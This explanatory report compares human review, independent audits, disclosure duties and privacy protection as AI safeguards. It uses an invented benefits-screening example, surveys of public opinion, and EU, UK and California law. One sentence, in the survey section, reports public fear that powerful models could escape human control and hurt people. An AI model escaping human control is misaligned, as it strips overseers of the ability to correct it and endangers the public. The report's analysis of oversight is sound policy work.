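# Safety Audits, Transparency Rules and Privacy Protections Compared with Human Review as Ways to Make AI Trustworthy

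## The four safeguards and what each one checks

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications, and public agencies use them to check claims for benefits. General-purpose models, which power chatbots and software agents, have no single task. The main worries about the most capable ones are large-scale misuse and behavior their developers did not intend. Lawmakers and researchers keep returning to four safeguards for both kinds of system. **Human review** means that a person examines a system's output in a particular case and can change it before or after it takes effect. In an **independent audit**, a body that neither built nor uses the system examines the system or its developer against stated criteria. A **disclosure duty** is a legal requirement to give the public, users or a regulator specified information about a system. **Privacy protection** covers the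 rules and techniques that limit how organizations collect, use, keep or reveal personal data.

Human review is slow because a person has to attend to every case, and it looks harder to justify as systems improve. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), calls this a paradox because oversight helps to improve a system, and the improvement adds to the pressure to cut the oversight. The question is whether outside audits, public disclosure of how a system works and legal protection for the data that go into it can replace human review of each decision or only supplement it.

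People who promote these safeguards seldom claim that one of them is enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) for outside audits of the leading AI companies as a complement to internal safety practices and regulation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly treats human oversight as one of several complementary measures (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). These are positions, though, and only evidence can show which errors would go uncaught if one safeguard were missing.

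An invented example can show how the safeguards differ. A public agency pays a housing benefit to people on low incomes and has bought an AI system from a software company to screen the claims. The system compares each claim with tax and payroll records and recommends payment or refusal. A caseworker then signs the decision. One claimant is a cleaner with two part-time employers. Both employers use the same payroll firm, and the system counts one of her wages twice. This puts her calculated income above the limit, so the system recommends refusal.

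| Safeguard | Who acts | When | On what information | Power over the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A caseworker, or an official who hears appeals | Before the decision takes effect, or on appeal | One claimant's file and the system's output | Can change that decision |
| Independent audit | An outside body | Before release, or at intervals afterwards | Many decisions, test results, internal documents | Usually reports and recommends; somebody else must act |
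| Disclosure duty | The agency or the software company | Before use, with each decision, or on a schedule | Whatever the law specifies | None directly; recipients may appeal, complain or investigate |
| Privacy protection | The agency and the company, under a regulator's eye | From collection to deletion | Personal data and the conclusions drawn from them | Can stop a use of data; does not settle whether a claim is valid |

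### Human review: the single case

A caseworker may have to sign each of the agency's refusals before it goes out, or refusals may go out automatically unless a supervisor stops one. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first role a gate and the second a switch, and use these images to define more precisely the common but loose terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". Every decision depends on the gate, while the switch affects only the decisions that the supervisor changes.

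A supervisor who monitors decisions and has the power to intervene can still save the cleaner's claim if they notice it in time. Supervision of overall performance, such as reviewing a monthly log of refusals or setting the limits within which the system may act, shapes later decisions but doesn't change hers. Baum and Laux draw the line at the moment the output takes effect, however long that takes. If the agency holds back a week's refusals until somebody has read them, that reader can still change each one. At a higher level, people decide what the system may be used for, approve its operating rules and can suspend it, which datos.gob.es calls "human in command". If the cleaner appeals, a person may examine her case, but by then she has gone without the money.

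Review of every case is the most direct of these arrangements and often the least practical. The European definitions in *Human Agency and Oversight* describe intervention in every decision as in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), periodic review after the fact will probably become more common as AI systems act more autonomously, because it allows people to oversee more activity. This changes what oversight can do for an individual, since periodic review mostly improves future decisions rather than correcting those already made.

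A signature does not prove that anybody has reviewed anything. A caseworker who must click "approve" on every claim, and does so without thinking, is a necessary part of the process but, as Baum and Laux point out, provides no oversight. The EDPS, drawing on earlier academic work, lists four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job. Poland's public employment service formally met the first condition between 2014 and 2019, when its advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

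The information reviewers see matters just as much. If the screen shows only the cleaner's total income, the caseworker can't see the mistake, but a careful caseworker could find it in a minute if the payslips were shown too. The Dutch data protection regulator therefore wants reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Reviewers can also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Baum and Laux describe a slower version of this problem, in which a clinician who works with a warning system for long enough may come to see danger the way the system scores it, even when overriding the system.

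Another limit of human review, which its supporters concede, is that it can't replace fixing a defective system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats frequent intervention as a sign that a system is defective and should not be put into use until the organization has dealt with the risks. A caseworker who corrects double-counted wages every morning is making repairs that the software company should make.

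### Independent audit: the pattern

An auditor would probably never open the cleaner's file, but she could still show that the double counting affects a whole group. She might compare refusals among claimants with one employer and claimants with several, or test the system with made-up claims before the agency starts using it. A caseworker, who sees one claim at a time, is not well placed to find such a pattern. But the auditor needs a standard to measure the system against. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) define audits as evaluations of performance relative to expected behavior. They recommend precise questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular rule of housing law, rather than whether it is biased. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also requires an effective external audit to end in a determination, such as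 pass or fail, that other people can act on.

A general-purpose model may have no claim file or single decision to sample, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as the model. This includes the company's information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would verify the company's specific claims and evaluate its practices against standards. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it.

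Who does the auditing matters as much as what they look at, but papers define the types of auditor differently. Suppose the software company hires a consultant to test the benefits system. Under the convention Raji and colleagues describe, the consultant may count as a "third party", because the company engaged an ostensibly independent outsider for the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same consultant an "external" auditor and reserves "third party" for auditors whom the audited organization did not hire. *AI auditing* (2024) classes an audit as internal if the auditor has any contract with the target. The label "external audit" alone therefore doesn't show whether the audited company hired the auditor.

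It helps to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, who set the scope and who controls publication. When a developer audits itself, its staff know the system and can see everything. An internal audit team can even have some independence from management, as *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes. But outsiders still have little reason to rely on the result, and companies rarely share internal audit findings with them, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

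A contractor whom the developer chooses may be only slightly more independent than an in-house auditor. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a self-audit if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. Their evidence comes mostly from outside AI. In a two-year randomized trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them instead of the firm they were inspecting. Car owners who can pick their own inspectors pick lenient ones, and software companies would probably do the same with auditors.

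An independent body, such as a regulator or an auditor appointed by one, avoids that conflict of interest. Journalists and academics avoid it too, but they have trouble getting access. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it but, according to the EDPS, met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Reviewers tend to have either access or independence, but not both. Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors deep, confidential access and attaching an assurance level to each audit, which is a grade for how much confidence its conclusion deserves given the access and checks behind it.

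A good audit can reveal that the system double-counts wages, but the finding will help only future claimants unless somebody orders the agency to reopen past refusals, including the cleaner's.

### Disclosure: what outsiders can learn

Disclosure to the person affected addresses the cleaner's problem most directly. If her refusal letter states that a computer system assessed her claim and gives the income figure it used, she can compare that figure with what she earns, see the mistake that the caseworker missed, and appeal. A letter that says only "income above the limit" gives her much less information. Either way, she now has to find the error herself, and she learns nothing about other claimants.

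The public needs different information. If the agency publishes refusal and error rates for different groups of claimants, a journalist or a tenants' association might notice that people with several jobs do badly, even if they couldn't tell which refusals were wrong. Pamuk, of the University of Oxford, argues that explanations aimed at individuals can leave them dependent on experts and officials, and calls for information about the whole system that ordinary citizens can understand. But someone has to use that information. *Transparent to whom?* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

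A regulator can receive information that the agency will not publish, such as the system's detailed rules or the software company's test records. Organizations usually defend secrecy on two grounds: applicants would game the system, or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both can happen but suspect that secrecy defended this way also hides bad design. They propose matching each disclosure to its audience. Error rates and their distribution across groups reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to game the system, so an agency can publish them with little harm. If they showed a suspicious pattern, the agency would then have to explain itself and reveal more. Brundage and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on openness alone for the most capable models, since many of the important details are legitimately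 confidential and take an expert to interpret.

A disclosure duty can also fail for reasons unrelated to its audience. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three such failures. The law might ask for information that does not serve its stated goal, nobody might check whether the information is true, or relevant and true information might not change how companies behave. If the agency publishes a description of its system that never mentions payroll records, it has complied, but the cleaner is no better off.

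### Privacy protection: the handling of data

Privacy rules cover whether the agency may look up the cleaner's payroll records, who in the office can read her file, and whether the software company may keep it to train its next product, and for how long. Privacy questions continue after collection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes seven states of information, from collected and retrieved through inferred and generated to acted upon, and the legal basis and retention rules may change in each. The system's conclusion that the cleaner earns too much is itself information about her, even though she never supplied it.

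The agency could answer all these questions satisfactorily and still refuse her wrongly. It may have been entitled to consult the payroll records, stored them securely and deleted them on time, but added up the figures incorrectly. An agency can also pay a claimant the right amount but harm her by leaking her medical history, and a caseworker who checks only the payment would miss this. Privacy protections and human review partly overlap, because some data protection laws also restrict decisions made without human involvement. Those restrictions protect the claimant by requiring human review rather than replacing it.

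A company does not protect anyone merely by disclosing that its training data include personal information. Shen and colleagues treat disclosure as a necessary first step, after which someone still has to act under privacy law. They also note that outsiders cannot find out whether the people in the data gave consent by questioning the trained model, so checking for consent requires access to the company's records.

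Privacy protections can also hinder review. The EDPS recommends that the reviewer's screen mask sensitive data that are not strictly necessary for the decision. That is sensible for a claimant's medical history, but if the agency also masks employers' names, the caseworker may not see the one detail that explains why the cleaner's income looked so high.

### Trust and trustworthiness

People often recommend these safeguards as ways to build trust, which can refer to either trust or trustworthiness. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early and much broader set of proposals for checking developers' claims, one party trusts another when evidence gives it confidence in the other's claims, and a developer is trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough of that evidence. On this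 view, air passengers rely on the laws, technologies and institutions behind airline safety, not on manufacturers' publicity. The paper acknowledges that deserving trust also depends on a developer's values and the recourse it offers people affected by its systems.

People often trust a system more or less than the evidence warrants. Suppose the agency adds the line "A caseworker has reviewed this decision" to its letters. Claimants may well feel reassured, even if the caseworker approves whatever appears on the screen. The EDPS warns that human review can lead both the organization and the people affected to assume that somebody will catch any mistake. It also warns that a clear explanation of a system's reasoning can make a flawed system seem credible. Conversely, if the software company corrects the double counting without announcing it, the system deserves more trust than before, but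 claimants have no reason to know that.

A survey that finds strong public support for human review therefore doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, and people may reject decisions made without human involvement even if the error rate is low. Public acceptance and error rates both matter to a government choosing safeguards, but they require different evidence.

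## What the public asks for in surveys

Surveys can show which safeguards people want and, if the questions are well designed, what they would give up to have them. Most pollsters ask about one measure at a time and learn only how many people find it acceptable. A few researchers have identified people's priorities by making them choose between options.

### Surveys that force a choice

The clearest ranking comes from *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* by Just Capital, which rates American companies on responsible business practices. In March 2026, it surveyed 2,012 US adults about AI-related issues using maximum-difference scaling (MaxDiff).

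In a MaxDiff survey, each person sees a few statements at a time, marks the most and least important, and then repeats this with another set. Suppose a screen lists human review, privacy, jobs and the environment. If someone marks privacy as most important and the environment as least important, their answer shows how they rank five of the six possible pairs. It does not show how they rank human review against jobs, but a later screen can include both again. Analysts then fit a model that gives each statement a weight. In the usual model, the chance that people pick a statement as most important is its weight divided by the total weight of all the statements on the screen. If privacy has a weight of 20 and jobs a weight of 10, people choosing between those two would pick privacy two times out of three.

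Because respondents can't call everything very important, the method shows differences that ordinary ratings hide. But the weights are only relative, so someone who cares passionately about every statement can produce the same ranking as someone who cares about none of them.

Americans in the Just Capital survey ranked three priorities highest: AI should not harm, deceive or manipulate people, humans should stay in charge of it, and companies should keep personal data safe and private. Using AI for advances in health, education and engineering also ranked high, above concerns about jobs and the environment. Human control and data privacy resemble two of the four safeguards compared here, while preventing harm is an aim that any of the four might serve. Keeping humans in charge is broader than human review, since a company could do it without anyone reviewing individual decisions. Audits and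 disclosure are not in the top three, but this is weak evidence that people value them less, because someone who wants to prevent deception may well see them as the way to do it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a different forced choice, a conjoint experiment. Researchers who run one describe each option as a bundle of features, vary the features at random, and work out from many choices how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. On each screen, respondents compared two invented proposals for regulating AI, which could differ in three ways:

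- the purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation;
- the regulation would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both on a seven-point scale. Safety and innovation proposals were equally likely to come with government control or an international scope, so those features can't explain why people chose one type more often than the other.

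People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. This implies that when the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

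The countries differed more on who should regulate than on the purpose of regulation:

| Country | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Technology firms, slightly | International |
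| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leans to safety, not statistically significant | Government | National |

The Chinese result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. If Chinese respondents had no preference, a gap at least as large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology. They also found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference to people's preferences.

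Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not vary the four safeguards themselves. A government rule meant to strengthen safety might require a caseworker to sign every refusal of a benefit, or it might require a yearly audit and no caseworker. Respondents did not have to say which they would prefer.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a British survey, came closer to asking people to choose between safeguards. It told them that AI systems often aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than humans can, but that nobody may be able to explain how a system reached a decision, and then offered several statements about the trade-off. Only 8% of people put accuracy ahead of explanation, while 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision. Among people aged 55 and over, the most popular statement was that humans should always make the decisions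 and be able to explain them. People aged 18 to 34 most often chose the statement that an explanation should sometimes be given even if accuracy suffers.

These answers would support giving the cleaner whose wages the benefits system counted twice both a caseworker and a letter explaining the refusal. But the statement older people preferred combines the two, so it can't show whether they would accept an automated decision with a good explanation, or a human decision with a poor one.

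*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US telephone survey from March by the Quinnipiac University Poll, asked what people would want if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, reads this as a sign of how little people trust AI. A simpler explanation for some of the 81% is that the question mentioned no drawback to using both, and people could reasonably suppose that two readers would catch more than one would. Fewer people might have chosen both if they had been told that the second reader would double the wait or sometimes overrule a correct result.

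In the same poll, 45% of people chose disclosure as the way to handle AI-generated images or audio in political ads, 38% chose an outright ban and 11% chose no regulation. Many of those who chose a ban would presumably have supported disclosure if the interviewers had asked only about that.

### Polls about one measure at a time

The highest percentages come from polls that offer no alternative. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and the September survey reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about rules for AI companies. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll on priorities for the US government by AP-NORC, a joint research center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup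 survey on who should make the rules and who should test the systems.

| Poll of US adults | What people responded to | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% |
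| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% |
| Labow, September 2026 | Keeping AI under human control as an "extremely" or "very" important government priority | About 80% |
| Vigers and Lall | Having independent experts test AI systems for safety before release | 72% |

Most of these questions concern the companies that build AI systems, and Verasight limited the first two to the most powerful ones. The answers give little evidence about whether people want an outside auditor to check the software at a benefits office.

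The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's wording is also ambiguous, because a company could certify for itself that it meets an independent safety standard, or an inspector could check. The Gallup question is more useful because it specifies the testers. In that survey, 72% wanted independent experts to do the testing, 48% the government and 37% each company. These figures add up to 157%, so many people wanted more than one kind of tester. Even the phrase "independent experts" leaves open who would choose and pay them, as the dispute over who counts as a "third party" shows.

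Along with preferring outsiders, Americans strongly distrust the AI industry. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight found that 43% thought the industry's proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. British opinion looks similar. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of people in a UK poll wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, which most auditors lack.

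"Human control" is the vaguest phrase. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the AP-NORC poll, reports the result alongside the fear that powerful models could escape human control and hurt people. It quotes a truck driver from Minnesota who brought up the film *Terminator*. He and a claimant who wants a caseworker to look at her payslips could both call human control "extremely important" and mean very different things. The figure of 8 in 10 is therefore good evidence that people want human oversight in the widest sense, but poor evidence about whether they want a person to review individual decisions.

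Polls that ask about specific decisions are better evidence of whether the public wants human review. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. Most Americans already use AI tools, so they are not objecting to the technology as such. But "supervision" could mean that a person signs off on each decision or that a manager looks over the results once a month.

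*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combined annual polling by the Health Foundation, a British charity, with workshops in which members of the public discussed how regulators should treat AI. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, the three workshops took place in March and April 2026, and their 78 participants broadly reflected the UK population. The participants largely supported AI in health care, provided it had strong safeguards. They considered accuracy and human oversight essential and put both ahead of faster adoption.

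Seventy-eight people are far too few to estimate national percentages, but workshop participants hear about a subject and argue over it before they give a view, so their views are less likely to be a first reaction to a pollster's phrase. Much larger polls give similar results. In *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), the Health Foundation describes a survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 National Health Service staff from August and September 2025. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports that the public put safety, human oversight and regulation ahead of speed or convenience when the pollsters presented trade-offs.

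The Ada Lovelace Institute survey again has the most relevant answers for decisions like the cleaner's. When asked about AI that assesses whether people qualify for welfare, 60% worried that officials would rely on it too much, 60% that it would not account for individual differences, and 54% about how transparent the decisions would be. People could also tick any measures that would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations came first with 72%, ahead of a way to appeal against a decision with 65%. NatCen, a British social research organization, describes this as an appeal "to a human" and adds that 61% ticked information on how decisions are made. The order is informative, but the gap between 65% and 61% is small, and a law could guarantee both the appeal and the information.

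Most of these surveys cover privacy as a worry, and fewer cover a particular privacy rule. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities of US adults expect AI to put their personal information at risk. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI systems. Concern about the security of personal information in welfare assessments rose from 19% to 33% in two years but remained well below concern about overreliance. When it comes to benefits decisions, people seem to worry more about a wrong or careless decision than about their data leaking.

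### Why high support cannot rank the safeguards

In a Verasight poll, 89% of respondents supported disclosure, 89% supported independent review, and 80% would let the government block a risky system. Since at most 22% can have failed to support either disclosure or review, at least 78% supported both, and by the same reasoning at least 58% supported all three measures. The poll doesn't show which measure those people would keep if they could have only one, because the percentages would be the same whether they all preferred disclosure or all preferred independent review.

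In the Verasight poll, 55% of respondents strongly supported disclosure and 53% strongly supported independent review. The poll's margin of error is 2.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

When survey questions mention a trade-off, it is nearly always between safety and faster progress. The September Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people would accept slower development in return for safety standards. Gallup asked a similar question, and Vigers and Lall report that 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to weigh safety against innovation, and the Health Foundation's pollsters asked them to weigh safeguards against speed and convenience. These results are good evidence that most people would accept some delay for the sake of safety. But the questions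 group all the safeguards together, while a government with a limited budget has to choose among them, because caseworkers and auditors are paid from the same funds.

The choice of answers also affects the results. Verasight's published results for the disclosure question list four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, that add up to 100%, so no one is recorded as unsure. In the same poll, 35% were unsure whether the government or the companies should have the final say in disputes over safety. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Some of the 89% probably have no settled view on safety tests but found it easy to agree that companies should publish them.

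A change of wording can move a result by more than the margin of error. Just Capital's respondents ranked using AI for advances in health, education and engineering above concerns about disruption to jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. The two groups may not disagree, because Just Capital described innovation by its benefits and asked about companies, while AP-NORC used only the general term and asked about the government. Questions about "human control" and "independent review" are just as open to this effect, because both terms sound good and neither mentions a drawback.

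Sampling also matters, though it is probably a smaller problem here than whether the questions measure the right thing. AP-NORC draws on a panel that NORC recruits by probability sampling, so each person's chance of selection is known, and Labow gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for its 2,140 interviews. The March Quinnipiac University Poll dialed random telephone numbers. Just Capital used a non-probability sample weighted to match the census, and it acknowledges that no sampling error can be calculated for it. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. They varied the proposals at random, which allows a fair comparison within the sample, but people who join online panels may differ from the rest of the country in how they feel about technology.

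The nearest thing to a comparison of the four safeguards is in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 47 countries. It asked whether people would be more willing to trust an AI system under various conditions, and three of the safeguards were on the list:

- 86% would trust the system more if people could opt out of having their data used;
- 84% would do so if a human could correct, override or challenge its output;
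- 74% would do so if an independent third party gave assurance about it.

Outside assurance came last of the eight conditions, ten points below human intervention. The gap suggests that an auditor's approval reassures people less than knowing that somebody can step in. It might also reflect how unfamiliar AI assurance is, since 83% of the respondents were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their country. The question measured trust rather than trustworthiness.

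The respondents rated each condition separately, though, and could agree with all of them. In these surveys, nobody had to choose among all four safeguards. A conjoint experiment could require that choice by asking people which of two benefits agencies they would prefer. One might have a caseworker read every refusal but no outside audits. The other might offer a yearly audit, a full explanation of each decision and strict limits on the use of claimants' data, but no caseworker. If the researchers also varied the waiting time and the number of wrong refusals, they could estimate how many more wrong refusals people would tolerate to have a person look at their case.

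## What lawmakers have required and proposed

Lawmakers have seldom made the choice between safeguards that such an experiment would force on people. Most AI laws combine several, and some let an organization skip one if it provides another. How much human review people get therefore depends on each law's wording.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies many of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered, and the Act also includes decisions about public benefits, such as the cleaner's. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the housing benefit example, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

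Article 14 sets out the human oversight duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
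- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

None of this obliges a caseworker to open the cleaner's file. Article 14 requires that someone be able to override the system, and how closely they must monitor it depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article requires a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

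The article also treats human oversight as a backstop, particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including technical documentation and record-keeping. The Act therefore requires human oversight in addition to the other safeguards.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias, and they found little in its history to explain why it names only this one. Besides trusting a system too much, people can distrust one that is more accurate than they are. Because the Act names only automation bias, a provider worried about fines might design its system to make reviewers too suspicious, and some claimants would lose money because a caseworker overrode a correct result.

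Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, all of which affect automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. They think it plausible to read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible as well. Otherwise the software company might comply by adding a warning to the manual, while the agency using the software gives each caseworker far more claims than anyone could check.

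A breach would be hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't show that the caseworker deferred to the machine, since she might have made the same mistake without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the timestamps of past decisions for signs that reviewers weren't paying attention. That evidence will exist only if somebody has kept records, so human review depends on documentation.

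Sometimes nobody can be certain what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Suppose the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. A reviewer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such figures. If the reviewer lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether she exercised judgment or went along with the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules.

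Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to hiring, benefits and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to supervise and certify systems.

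Older systems have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules will apply to a private employer's hiring system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. If the housing agency already has its software and doesn't significantly change the design, the cleaner may have to wait until then. The AI Omnibus also weakened a duty that directly affects reviewers. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

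### The right to a human in privacy law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has contained a right to human intervention since it took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a housing benefit would qualify. There are three exceptions:

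- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorizes the decision, that law sets the safeguards, so the cleaner's right to human intervention would depend on her country's legislation.

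Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might argue that it doesn't apply when a caseworker signs every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, a decision counts as automated if it rested decisively on the automated result, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. The cleaner's refusal might therefore count as automated despite the signature. By the same reasoning, an agency could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. But Laux and Ruschemeier add that the law doesn't make clear how much human involvement is enough, and that an outsider can hardly prove who really made a decision.

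The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so approval without real review should not count. For most decisions, though, a human now gets involved only afterwards and only if somebody asks, so people who don't suspect a mistake are less likely to benefit.

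The European Commission proposed loosening the EU version in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labor, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on such decisions. National governments seem to have shared some of these doubts, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise among them that appeared to drop the change to Article 22.

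The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on their negotiating position in October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but would allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards. noyb's *AI* calls the result "massive loopholes for AI". The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could start, so Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

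### When one safeguard excuses another

California's rules on automated decision-making are the clearest example of how human involvement can release an organization from other duties. The state's privacy regulator completed them in September 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. They cover significant decisions about housing, jobs, education, lending and health care. A business that automates such decisions must notify people beforehand, let them opt out and, on request, explain how it used the technology in their case. The rules apply only to businesses, so they could help the cleaner against a corporate landlord but not against a public agency.

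The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, which would have included many systems that have a reviewer. A covered business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

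To meet California's definition, reviewers must do much more than click a button. But the business is the first to judge whether its reviewers meet it. If the business decides that they do, applicants get no notice under these rules and may never learn that there was a system to ask about.

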